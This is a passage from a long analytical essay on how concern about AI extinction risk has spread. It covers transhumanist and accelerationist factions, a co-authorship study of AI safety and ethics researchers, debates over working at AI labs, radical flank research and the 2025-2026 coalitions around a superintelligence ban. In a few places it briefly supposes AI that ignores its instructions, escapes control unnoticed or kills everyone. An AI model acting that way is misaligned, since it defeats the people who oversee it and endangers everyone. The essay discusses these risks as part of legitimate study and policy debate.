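Humanity+ still has a declaration that calls for heavy spending on reducing existential risks, but its president, Ben Goertzel, thinks the risk from AI is small and the benefits will be enormous. Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", knows the opposing arguments well because he was once director of research at Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. In 2010 he publicly rejected what he called its "Scary Idea", that anyone who built advanced AI without a proof of its safety would very probably end the human race.

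The largest transhumanist association now has a leader who disagrees with the best-known warning from the movement. Technoprogressives, as people on Hughes's side now call themselves, mostly take the danger more seriously. They argue that nobody will enjoy the benefits of new technology unless someone identifies the risks early enough to control them. Other transhumanists want an immediate halt to advanced AI, and a few are successionists.

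Accelerationists share many of the extropians' hopes but are impatient with warnings about existential risk. Effective accelerationism began on Twitter as a mixture of jokes, provocation and sincere belief. Its followers want civilisation to use as much energy as it can and to climb the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they use. They borrowed part of their name and outlook from Nick Land, a British philosopher who wanted to speed up technological capitalism until it transformed society. Their most influential ally is the investor Marc Andreessen. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) lists "existential risk" among the names of a campaign that he thought had demoralised people about technology for sixty years.

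Some transhumanists propose countering the dangers of AI by enhancing people. Laurent Alexandre, a French surgeon and entrepreneur, wants to improve human abilities so that workers can compete with machines. Elon Musk's company Neuralink is developing brain implants, partly in the hope that people can merge with AI instead of becoming obsolete. Yudkowsky has suggested making some humans clever enough to work out how to control a superintelligence.

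All of these plans are slow. A child born tomorrow with improved genes wouldn't be ready to do research for about twenty years. A brain implant might also give a hostile AI something else to hack. Yudkowsky's version makes sense only if people stop building more powerful AI in the meantime, which he wants them to do. His transhumanist hope gives him an extra reason to ask for a long pause, although a campaigner would be unwise to lead with it.

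### AI safety and AI ethics

A wider gap separates AI safety researchers from AI ethics researchers, who study harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination. Both groups think companies neglect the damage their products might do, so one might expect them to cooperate. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measures how often they do.

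They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 114 terms typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics, and used a language model to discard papers that contained a term but weren't about either subject. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They scored each paper by the share of its matched terms that were safety terms, so three safety terms and one ethics term would score 0.75. About 45% of the papers were pure safety, 46% pure ethics and the rest mixed.

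Roytburg and Miller then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same camp. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers.

The overall figure is higher than either camp's figure because a collaboration between the camps counts once in the total but lowers both camps' scores. The percentages imply that, out of every 100 collaborations, about 47 are within safety, 36 within ethics and 17 between the two. If these researchers had picked partners regardless of camp, about 49 of the 100 would have been between the two camps.

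However, the three percentages fit together exactly only if the count leaves out everybody with a mixed record, which describes 2,328 of the 4,564 repeat authors (51%). The 83.1% therefore covers specialists at the two ends of the field, and it would be wrong to say that four fifths of all collaborations stay inside one camp. But one stray ethics term in a safety paper was enough to make an author "mixed", so the 51% doesn't show that half of the repeat authors work across both camps.

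Other measurements also show a divide, but a smaller one. Roytburg and Miller looked for chains of co-authors connecting a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. Chains of up to five links connected 16.9% of such pairs, compared with 21.5% when they assigned the labels at random. They also warn that the connections are fragile, because the best-connected 5% of authors are on 88.1% of the shortest routes between the camps. The figure was 86.4% with random labels, so most of that concentration comes from a few people having many co-authors, as in most sciences.

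Roytburg and Miller trace the separation to two complaints. Ethics researchers say that talk of extinction takes money, talent and attention from people whom AI is already harming. Safety researchers and engineers say that demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" are too vague to build into a system. The first complaint is partly aimed at longtermism, so the field's transhumanist ancestry probably makes some ethicists less willing to cooperate. It can't be the whole explanation, because the two groups also have different training, go to different conferences and apply to different funders, which is usually enough to keep academics apart.

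It is also unclear how much the separation has hurt the spread of concern about extinction. Roytburg and Miller think it has damaged policy, and complain that the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts wrote for governments, largely neglected bias, while UNESCO's recommendations on AI ethics left out long-term catastrophe. The first example is unfair, because the safety report has a section on bias. Researchers can also support the same law without writing papers together. A rule that made companies report serious accidents, or let outsiders inspect their systems, would help researchers in both camps.

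The split does more damage when one side treats the other's success as its own loss. In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Gebru and three co-authors published a reply criticising the letter's focus on hypothetical dangers and its longtermist outlook. They wanted regulation too, but a legislator who wanted to do nothing could now cite the disagreement among AI's critics.

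### Whether to work for the companies

AI safety researchers disagree most bitterly about whether to work at the companies building AI. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave an unusually frank defence of doing so in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), where he explained that he wanted to help write the document that describes how Anthropic's model, Claude, should behave.

He acknowledged that better instructions won't help much if the main danger is an AI that ignores them. He still thought the work was worth trying, partly because an obedient AI could also cause a catastrophe if people gave it the wrong instructions, as in the story of King Midas. He also expected to learn how AI development worked in practice after years of writing about it from a distance.

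He thought there was a double-digit percentage chance that technology like Anthropic's would destroy humanity's future, and that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He wrote that in a wiser world none of them would be allowed to try. The only justification he could see was that somebody else would build it otherwise. He thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm, but he wasn't sure, and he argued that a person could do good inside an organisation that was harmful overall.

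Several of the drawbacks Carlsmith considered affect how well a warning spreads:

- Anthropic already employs so many safety researchers that hiring more could make them think alike and leave fewer people willing to criticise the company.
- Employees may censor themselves. Carlsmith agreed to get approval for anything he wrote about his work there, but could write freely on other subjects if he made clear that he spoke only for himself.
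- The public may trust a company more because people known for worrying about AI have joined it.

He hoped that publishing his reservations would reduce the last problem. It probably did among people who read long posts about AI safety, but customers and ministers are more likely to notice only that a philosopher who worries about the risks took the job.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, came to the opposite conclusion in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), which he addressed on 8 October to researchers he had trained and others who had built on his work. He admitted that he had played down the danger for years because he didn't want to believe his life's work could do harm. After ChatGPT was released, he found this too difficult to keep up.

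Bengio conceded that people inside the companies have far more information and resources than outsiders. But he didn't think their safety work was slowing the race, and he thought it sometimes conflicted with the company's aim of releasing its next model. He rejected the argument that each company has to win because only it can be trusted, and the same argument about America and China. He was also recruiting for his non-profit, LawZero, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design. He told his readers that it lacked time "and people like you", though Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it.

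Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team a few weeks earlier to join METR, an independent organisation that tests how dangerous AI systems are. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) described former colleagues who were terrified of what they were building but felt trapped, because less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped and they might take part in something terrible if they carried on. He doubted that politicians would restrain the companies while outsiders could not see what was happening. He wrote that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. Companies that agreed among themselves to slow down might also be breaking antitrust law.

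Carlsmith and Benton disagree less than their career moves suggest. Both think the companies are imposing an unacceptable risk and want some way to restrain them. Carlsmith points out that a company can help by sharing evidence of danger and supporting regulation. Benton wants somebody independent to check the evidence. That person would need cooperation from people inside the companies, whom the public has little reason to believe without an independent check.

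So far this split has probably helped the concern to spread. People had resigned from AI companies with similar warnings before Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026. The difference this time, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, was that important staff who were still at the company publicly agreed with him. A company can dismiss one former employee as disgruntled, and sceptics can dismiss a current employee's warning as advertising, but it is harder to dismiss both when they agree. If everybody had followed Bengio's advice a year earlier, nobody would have been left at Anthropic to support Coxon.

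### Evaporative cooling

Sorting people like this risks making groups more extreme. Doubters are usually the first to leave a group under strain, and when moderate members leave, the average view becomes more extreme even if nobody who remains has changed their mind. Yudkowsky called this effect evaporative cooling in a 2007 essay, by analogy with a hot liquid, which cools as its fastest molecules escape.

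Suppose five members score 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 on a scale of how extreme their views are. The average is 6. If the two lowest leave, the average rises to 8.

One departure can also cause another. If members leave once they are at least three points below the average, which starts at 6, only the member who scores 2 leaves at first. The average of the remaining four then rises to 7, which puts the member who scores 4 three points below it, so that member leaves too. The average rises to 8, and the departures stop because the member who scores 6 is only two points below it.

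This may have happened to the transhumanist societies, though along a different dimension. Many of the people most worried about extinction moved to universities, AI safety organisations and the rationalist community. Sotala described how members with serious research ambitions drifted away from the lists. Those who stayed would then, on average, have been less worried about AI and fonder of the movement for its own sake. Goertzel now leads Humanity+, which is consistent with this, but one president is poor evidence, and he had held his view for years. Testing the idea properly would require surveying the same members before and after the others left, but the association's surveys from the 2000s didn't follow people over time.

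At AI companies, Bengio's advice could produce the same effect in reverse. If the five scores measure how worried employees are and the two most worried resign, the average falls from 6 to 4. The company then has the same computers and fewer people who might object to how it uses them. Bengio could reply that the worried employees had hardly slowed the company down, and that losing skilled staff might slow it more. Whether he would be right depends on whether the people who leave are harder to replace as engineers or as objectors. I expect most companies with plenty of money would find engineers easier to replace, but a lab that lost much of its best staff at once might have to slow down.

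When moderate people leave the outside campaign for jobs in companies or institutes, the campaigners who remain may also become angrier and ask for more. Growth counters this, because each cautious newcomer scoring 2 or 4 lowers the average, and AI safety has gained far more people than it has lost.

### Whether extremists help moderates

An extreme group can affect support for the moderate groups associated with it, which sociologists call the radical flank effect. The effect is positive if the extremists make the moderates look reasonable, and negative if the public decides that they are all equally bad.

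Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this in two online experiments with Americans. In the first, 1,116 people read about an animal rights group. Some read that it held peaceful marches, and others that it blocked traffic and threw blood and entrails over meat lorries. The researchers separately varied whether the group wanted better conditions on farms or a complete end to the use of animals. Everybody then read the same description of a second, moderate group and rated it.

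The second experiment, with 1,656 people, was about the climate movement. The radical activists damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. The radical aim was to end all use of fossil fuels within a year. The table shows how people rated the moderate group, depending on the tactics of the group they had read about first.

| Rating of the moderate group | Animal rights, 7-point scale: after peaceful group | After radical group | Climate, 100-point scale: after peaceful group | After radical group |
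|---|---|---|---|---|
| How radical its tactics seemed | 2.28 | 2.15 | 19.14 | 14.94 |
| How much people identified with it | 4.09 | 4.44 | 53.78 | 59.02 |
| Support for it | 5.01 | 5.25 | 69.31 | 73.15 |

Support for the moderates rose slightly in both experiments, by about a seventh of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely people's answers vary. In the animal rights experiment, however, the radicals' violent and disruptive tactics reduced their own support by almost a full point, about four times what the moderates gained.

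Only the tactics clearly affected support for the moderates. A radical aim reduced support for the group that held it but had no detectable effect on the moderates' support. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public pays more attention to what activists do than to what they say they want.

Later research is mixed. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) reported a positive link in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, but a link alone can't show that the protests caused the increase.

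The largest experiment found that extreme protests brought no benefit to moderates. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* describes a survey of 8,001 French citizens, some of whom read about a peaceful march, an occupied office, blocked public transport or damaged infrastructure. The more extreme the protest, the more it reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the movement and support for climate policies such as a carbon tax. In *Worth the Risk?*, Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025) found a milder effect, with people disliking obstructive protests but supporting the protesters' goals about as much as before.

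Violence may explain some of the difference. A 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen, summarised in the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*, found effects in both directions and judged a negative one more likely when radicals use violence. Moderates can benefit even when the public dislikes the radicals, but only if it finds the radicals' grievance understandable. The point about violence doesn't fit Simpson's second experiment very well, since throwing stones at people's cars is violent by most standards and the moderates still gained.

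### Why transhumanists are not a radical flank

The experiments give little support for the idea that transhumanists help cautious AI researchers by making calls for safety tests look sensible beside the wish to live for a thousand years. Radical tactics helped the moderates in those experiments, whereas transhumanists pursue radical aims through ordinary tactics such as conferences, declarations and mailing lists.

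A radical flank also wants more of what the moderates want. Someone who demands an end to all fossil fuels within a year makes a fifteen-year plan look modest, because the two proposals differ only in speed. Similarly, a campaigner who demands a worldwide ban on superintelligent AI might make compulsory safety tests look modest. Wanting to be frozen after death is a separate cause, and hearing about it gives a legislator no reason to think the tests are a reasonable compromise. Many transhumanists also want fewer restrictions on AI than the professor does.

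The order and timing of information also matter. People in Simpson's experiments read about two separately named groups within a few minutes, which made the contrast easy to see. Simpson and colleagues warn that if more time passed between the two, people might carry their dislike of the first group over to the second. They also expect the benefit to shrink or become a loss if opponents persuade the public that the two groups are one. Gebru and Torres's acronym encourages people to see transhumanists, effective altruists and longtermists as one group.

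If moderates openly distance themselves from the radicals, the contrast between them should become stronger. Disagreements among transhumanists may therefore be useful. Goertzel dismisses the danger of extinction and Yudkowsky is terrified of it, which shows that the fear doesn't simply follow from being a transhumanist. But few people outside these circles have heard of either man, so the disagreement is likely to reassure only the officials and journalists who already follow the subject closely.

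## Alliances with people who oppose transhumanism

Some of the best-known people now warning about AI detest transhumanism. If they can alarm the public without sharing any transhumanist hopes, the spread of concern about extinction no longer depends on the transhumanist movement, and might be faster if people who raise that concern openly broke with the movement.

In his 2005 history, Bostrom described a forerunner of this alliance. He wrote that bioconservatives, who oppose using technology to extend human abilities or change human biology, came from groups that "traditionally have had little in common". Religious conservatives on the right and environmentalists on the left both objected to the genetic modification of humans. Leading bioconservatives could want the same restrictions despite having different reasons. Leon Kass, who chaired President George W. Bush's bioethics council, feared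 that people who mastered their own biology would lose the meaning of things like sex and work. Francis Fukuyama, who sat on the same council, expected violence and oppression.

Twenty years later a similar coalition formed around AI, with trade unions supplying much of its left wing.

### Two statements

The Future of Life Institute launched the first of two joint statements, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks, to be lifted only when scientists broadly agree that the work can be done safely and controllably and there is "strong public buy-in". This goes further than the institute's 2023 call for a six-month pause in AI training, which Silicon Valley ignored, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025).

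*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists some of the first people to sign the call. They include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, a former chairman of America's Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI. Steve Bannon, a former aide to Donald Trump, signed, as did Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised a 2023 letter about extinction, called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

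The second statement, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, came out on 4 March 2026. Hardin (2026), in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, describes several drafting workshops and a final meeting in New Orleans. The Verge reported that Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, had invited the participants. Randi Weingarten, who leads a large American teachers' union, helped with the drafting but couldn't attend. She said the union and the institute had been on "parallel tracks" without knowing it.

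| | *Statement on Superintelligence* | *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Demands | One | 33 principles |
| Superintelligence | Prohibit until safe and publicly supported | The same |
| Extinction | Last in a list of concerns in the introduction | Not mentioned |
| Changing human beings | Not mentioned | Condemns a "fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity |
| Signatures | 71,390 | 908 prominent people and 313 organisations |

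The October statement addressed only one danger, as Bertrand Russell's did in 1955, so a transhumanist who feared extinction could sign it. The March declaration would be harder to sign because it objects to altering humanity, which transhumanists hope to do. It also rules out legal personhood for AI systems, which would disappoint anyone who expects digital minds to deserve rights.

A long list of principles gives people more reasons to refuse. Someone with a 98% chance of accepting each of the declaration's 33 principles, independently of the rest, has only about a 51% chance of accepting them all. Real opinions aren't independent, and people sign things they don't wholly agree with. But the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, America's main trade union federation, endorsed only the "spirit" of the declaration and attached its own demands, including stronger collective bargaining.

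### National conservatives

Bostrom opened his history of transhumanism with the Sumerian legend of King Gilgamesh, who finds a plant that restores youth but loses it to a snake. He used the story to show how old the wish to escape death is. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, opened with the same legend when he attacked transhumanism at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington on 4 September 2025. Hawley drew the moral that people are creatures, not gods, and that this is no failing. He concluded that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist".

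Hawley argued that transhumanists must hold farmers and construction workers in contempt, because these workers live by their bodies and transhumanists want to overcome the ordinary limits of body and mind. He worried that AI would give still more power to an elite that looks down on everyone else. The argument about contempt is weak, since a surgeon who wants to cure paralysis needn't despise people who can't walk. But his worry about power doesn't depend on that argument, because a company that automated most jobs would be very powerful even if its owners respected the workers it replaced.

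He wanted to reserve many jobs for humans, including driving, and to let people sue companies that train AI on their data. He also wanted the government to inspect the most advanced AI systems, as many AI safety researchers do, but he never mentioned extinction.

Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor who has written about the dangers of AI for a decade, did mention the risk of extinction at the same conference. In *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025), he puts the chance that superintelligence would doom humanity at well over 50%. He told the audience that superintelligence would ruin survival, education, work, marriage and religion. But he had found that many people seemed "weirdly unconcerned" about extinction, so he spent most of the talk on what would happen if humanity survived.

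He presented each danger in terms suited to his listeners. He described AI systems as immigrants who would multiply inside data centres, take people's jobs and never assimilate. He described their makers as atheists "summoning" a god made of sand, the raw material of silicon chips.

Miller also answered the objection that China will build superintelligence if America doesn't. In an ordinary arms race, each country gains by building the weapon while its rival holds back, so neither can trust a promise to stop. Miller thinks whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it, so nobody would be tempted to cheat on a ban. His argument works only if both governments agree with him about the danger. A government that put the risk at 10%, and expected to dominate the world otherwise, might well cheat.

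Kaj Sotala, who wrote in 2009 about how people drift away from transhumanist societies, expected to like the talk but objected to its list of enemies, which included rationalists among the people with a false religion of AI. Sotala thought that anyone persuaded by the talk would discount the opinions of many of the people who had worked hardest on AI safety. Miller replied that treaties weren't enough, that campaigners had to "morally stigmatize" anyone connected with building superintelligence, and that technical safety work often just made the companies look responsible.

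### Churches

Pope Leo XIV spoke in 2025 of AI's challenges to "human dignity, justice, and labor", words that Miller quoted to the national conservatives. In May 2026 he made AI the subject of his first encyclical (an authoritative letter on Catholic teaching), *Magnifica Humanitas*. He wrote that AI must be "disarmed", according to Catholic News Service's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*. The dangers the article reports most prominently are inequality, weaker human relationships and critical thinking, concentrated power, and threats to peace.

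Most of these concern how people live with AI, and a Catholic could accept them all without thinking that AI might kill everyone. Campaigners for a pause still welcomed the encyclical, as in PauseAI's *Let's disarm AI, says Pope Leo*. They had some reason to, because the pope had himself talked about a pause well before the uproar over AI in September 2026 (Wysocki, 2026, *What Pope Leo has said about an 'A.I. pause'*). The Trump administration was less welcoming. America Magazine (2026), a Jesuit publication, reported that Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said he hadn't known "tech editorializing" was part of a pope's job.

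Two American evangelical leaders who signed the October statement came closer to the AI safety researchers' main fear, without mentioning posthumans. Johnnie Moore, an early supporter of Trump, wants powerful AI tools to cure diseases but objects to smarter-than-human machines "that nobody knows how to control". Walter Kim, of the National Association of Evangelicals, also warned against building machines that people can't control.

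Other Christians oppose AI and human enhancement together, much as the bioconservatives of 2005 might have. In *Fighting for a Better Future*, Littlejohn announces a new conservative group, the Alliance for a Better Future, and argues that the state may have to step in when "hacking the human person gets too easy". But not all religious critics treat AI companies as enemies. In *Silicon Valley has more pro-human allies than you think*, Camosy (2026) grants that transhumanism has a foothold in Silicon Valley, but thinks many people at the AI labs share the Church's view of humanity.

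### Humans First

For about a month in 2026, Humans First contained a coalition very like the one Bostrom had described. In March, it held a meeting in a New York church hall. Joe Allen, an associate of Bannon's, represented the right. One of the organisers was Jeremy Ornstein, who had become known through the Sunrise Movement, a group of young climate activists.

Allen had written about AI for Bannon's programme, *War Room*, and thinks transhumanism is a threat to society. In 2025 he met Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang of the Center for AI Safety, and they discussed starting a popular movement. Zhang and a colleague set up the organisation in January 2026, and the centre lent it money. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* gives a detailed account. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has also given the centre more than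 $10.5 million.

Allen, who rejects transhumanism, helped AI safety campaigners reach the audience of *War Room*. He calls these partners "doomers" and has never been convinced that AI will destroy humanity, but he thought their warnings could be the basis of a social movement even if they were exaggerated.

In April the organisation dropped its left wing and became a conservative group. Its new chair, Amy Kremer, had been an early leader of the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, and helped organise the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. She said that left and right speak to their supporters too differently to share an organisation. Allen had wanted it to stay non-partisan, and quit.

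The alliance became narrower, but it gained a way to reach the president. In May, more than 60 of Trump's supporters, including Bannon, signed a Humans First letter asking him to examine and approve the most powerful AI models before release. Trump might have ignored the same request from the Center for AI Safety.

### Fake grassroots and "doomers"

Opponents soon accused Humans First of astroturfing, or passing off a campaign by wealthy interests as a popular movement. The harshest accusations come from partisan outlets. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* complains that the group's website doesn't mention the effective altruists who founded it. The Dossier's publisher, Jordan Schachtel, is also a policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, a political group. The Daily Wire, a conservative site, says the group "poses as conservative" while using a left-wing network to set up protests.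 *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), in the Washington Examiner, also a conservative outlet, includes Kremer's response.

Kremer says she doesn't know Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune supports Coefficient Giving, and that Humans First hasn't taken his money. She also says she hadn't heard of effective altruism until a few months earlier. But she acknowledges that the group still has to repay the centre's loan, and she won't disclose the amount. The accusers are therefore right about where Humans First came from and partly right about its money.

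Critics of Humans First are less convincing about its supporters. At a protest against a data centre in New Jersey in July, Transformer's reporter found more than 30 people standing in wildfire smoke and heavy rain. Their politics varied, and few knew much about Humans First beyond its name; they had come to stop the data centre. A political consultant claimed, apparently wrongly, that photographs of the group's protesters were AI-generated. Another critic, Nathan Leamer, compared Kremer to a leader of the storming of the Bastille, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that she has no real followers.

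Leamer helps run the campaigning arm of Leading the Future, a political fund supported by Andreessen's investment firm and by Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI. If having rich donors discredits a campaign, that applies to Leamer's campaign as well.

These critics want conservatives to see Humans First as a front for effective altruists and Democrats. This is also stigma by association, but it doesn't rely on transhumanism, so publicly attacking transhumanism doesn't protect a campaign whose opponents are looking at its donors. The criticism seems to have worked to some extent. In Transformer's view, it played a significant part in the decision to drop the left wing, though it was mostly confined to social media and private conversations in Washington.

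Calling people "doomers" is a simpler attack. The Dossier puts "AI Doomsayers" in its headline. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" in October 2025. Transformer's publisher receives money from the Future of Life Institute. The "doomer" label is also wrong for many of the people it's applied to. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% expects humanity to survive, and people who campaign for a ban presumably think one could work.

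Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House national security official who signed the October statement, replied that nobody should treat the subject as a fight between "so called doomers and optimists". Stuart Russell, another signatory, pointed out that the companies' own developers say the technology has a significant chance of causing extinction. Russell's reply is better because it turns attention from the campaigners' mood to the evidence.

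### Public attention in September 2026

Jacob Coxon gave Russell's argument a much larger audience when he announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. By the time PBS News Hour led with the story the next day, his post had more than 70 million views. The count had passed 150 million by 10 September, according to Forlini (2026), though one person can account for several views.

*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that he wasn't the first to give such a warning. But his credentials were unusually good, since he had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. It would also be hard to accuse him of trying to raise the value of his own stake, because he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before he would have gained any shares. Fortune (2026) reported that Hubinger, who worked at Anthropic, backed him and added that the company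 had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence.

The biggest burst of attention began with researchers at an AI company, not with transhumanists or their religious opponents. Forlini complained that Coxon had left the public anxious without saying what anyone should do. Organised campaigns could provide that guidance, since the Future of Life Institute, PauseAI and Humans First all had demands ready.

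In a Quinnipiac poll the same month, 73% of US adults said they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (Our World in Data, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, November 2026). This is good evidence that the concern has spread far beyond the people who once discussed it on mailing lists. It is weaker evidence of acceptance, because people can be somewhat concerned about a danger they think very unlikely, and a pollster who asks about human survival suggests the idea to respondents.

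The poll can't show how much of the concern was due to Coxon either. A year earlier, most respondents to the Future of Life Institute's survey had already called extinction and loss of control a "very good reason" not to build superhuman AI. The parties differed little even in 2025, when 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans told Pew they were more worried than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Bannon and Kremer were probably organising Republicans who were already worried.

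### Who still organises the alliance

This can be read as proof that concern about existential risk has spread beyond its founders. A pope, two evangelical leaders and Bannon can reach people who would never have joined the World Transhumanist Association, and some of these figures are more persuasive because they reject transhumanism.

But people with links to the older network did much of the organising. The Future of Life Institute convened both statements and set aside up to $8 million for a related advertising campaign in five states. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, co-founded the institute, and Elon Musk paid for its first research grants. Hendrycks's centre, which has received effective altruist funding, helped to create Humans First. Both organisations belong with the successor communities rather than the transhumanist associations, and Hendrycks has attacked the idea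 that AI should replace humanity.

The institute called for a ban on superintelligence in both of its statements and mentioned extinction in the October one. Hawley and the pope, who had platforms of their own, put work, liberty and human dignity first. Miller is a conservative who takes the risk of extinction fully seriously, but he has followed AI for 35 years and posts his talks on LessWrong. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that conservatives can spread alarm about AI on their own, while the specific warning about extinction still comes mostly from people who learned it in the successor communities or at AI companies.

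An open break with transhumanists could therefore backfire if campaigners rejected as broad a group as Miller does. They would then be attacking Hubinger, whose support made Coxon harder to dismiss. Listeners taught to see every Anthropic researcher as a traitor to humanity would have less reason to believe either man. The October statement avoided this problem by leaving out transhumanism, and it still attracted Bannon.

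### What gets lost when causes merge

Broad alliances can reduce the fidelity with which a concern spreads, because people who sign the same statement may mean different things by it. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he signed the October statement calling for a ban on superintelligence because he thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt also signed, but he said that when technology companies talk about superintelligence, they mean products that imitate people, "groom our kids" and sell advertising.

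The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted in April that the safety movement's new allies don't necessarily share its most extreme fears. This matters because the same laws often don't address everyone's fears.

| Worry | A measure that would answer it | Likely effect on the risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots harm children | Age checks and testing before release | Small |
| AI takes people's jobs | Reserving work such as driving for humans | Some, if lower profits slow the building of more powerful AI |
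| A data centre spoils a town | Refusing permission for the site | Small, if the company builds elsewhere |
| AI escapes control and kills everyone | Banning superintelligence until it is safe | Large, if governments can enforce it |

A legislature could pass rules for children's chatbots, satisfy many of the alliance's supporters and leave the danger of extinction almost unchanged. Companies might gladly accept such rules if that took the pressure off their most advanced research. On the other hand, a government that has learned to test chatbots and hold developers liable will find it easier to regulate something more dangerous. The smaller causes also keep people involved between scares, because they offer something to protest against before superintelligence exists, such as the building site the New Jersey protesters marched to.

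For the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), 1,004 likely voters chose between pairs of opposing statements about AI. The institute reports that 73% wanted to protect children from manipulative AI and 69% wanted to prohibit superintelligence until someone proves it safe. The small gap suggests that campaigners don't have to hide a call for prohibition behind child protection, although the institute wrote the questions and has an interest in the answers.

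The alliance also hides a disagreement about how long a ban should last. The institute's October 2025 survey found that 64% of Americans opposed developing superhuman AI for now, including 34% who would allow it once it was confirmed to be safe and controllable and 30% who thought nobody should ever build it. Nearly half of the statement's apparent supporters therefore want a permanent ban, which isn't in the statement. Moore, who calls superintelligence immoral and unnecessary as well as dangerous, would presumably still object even if scientists agreed that it was safe.
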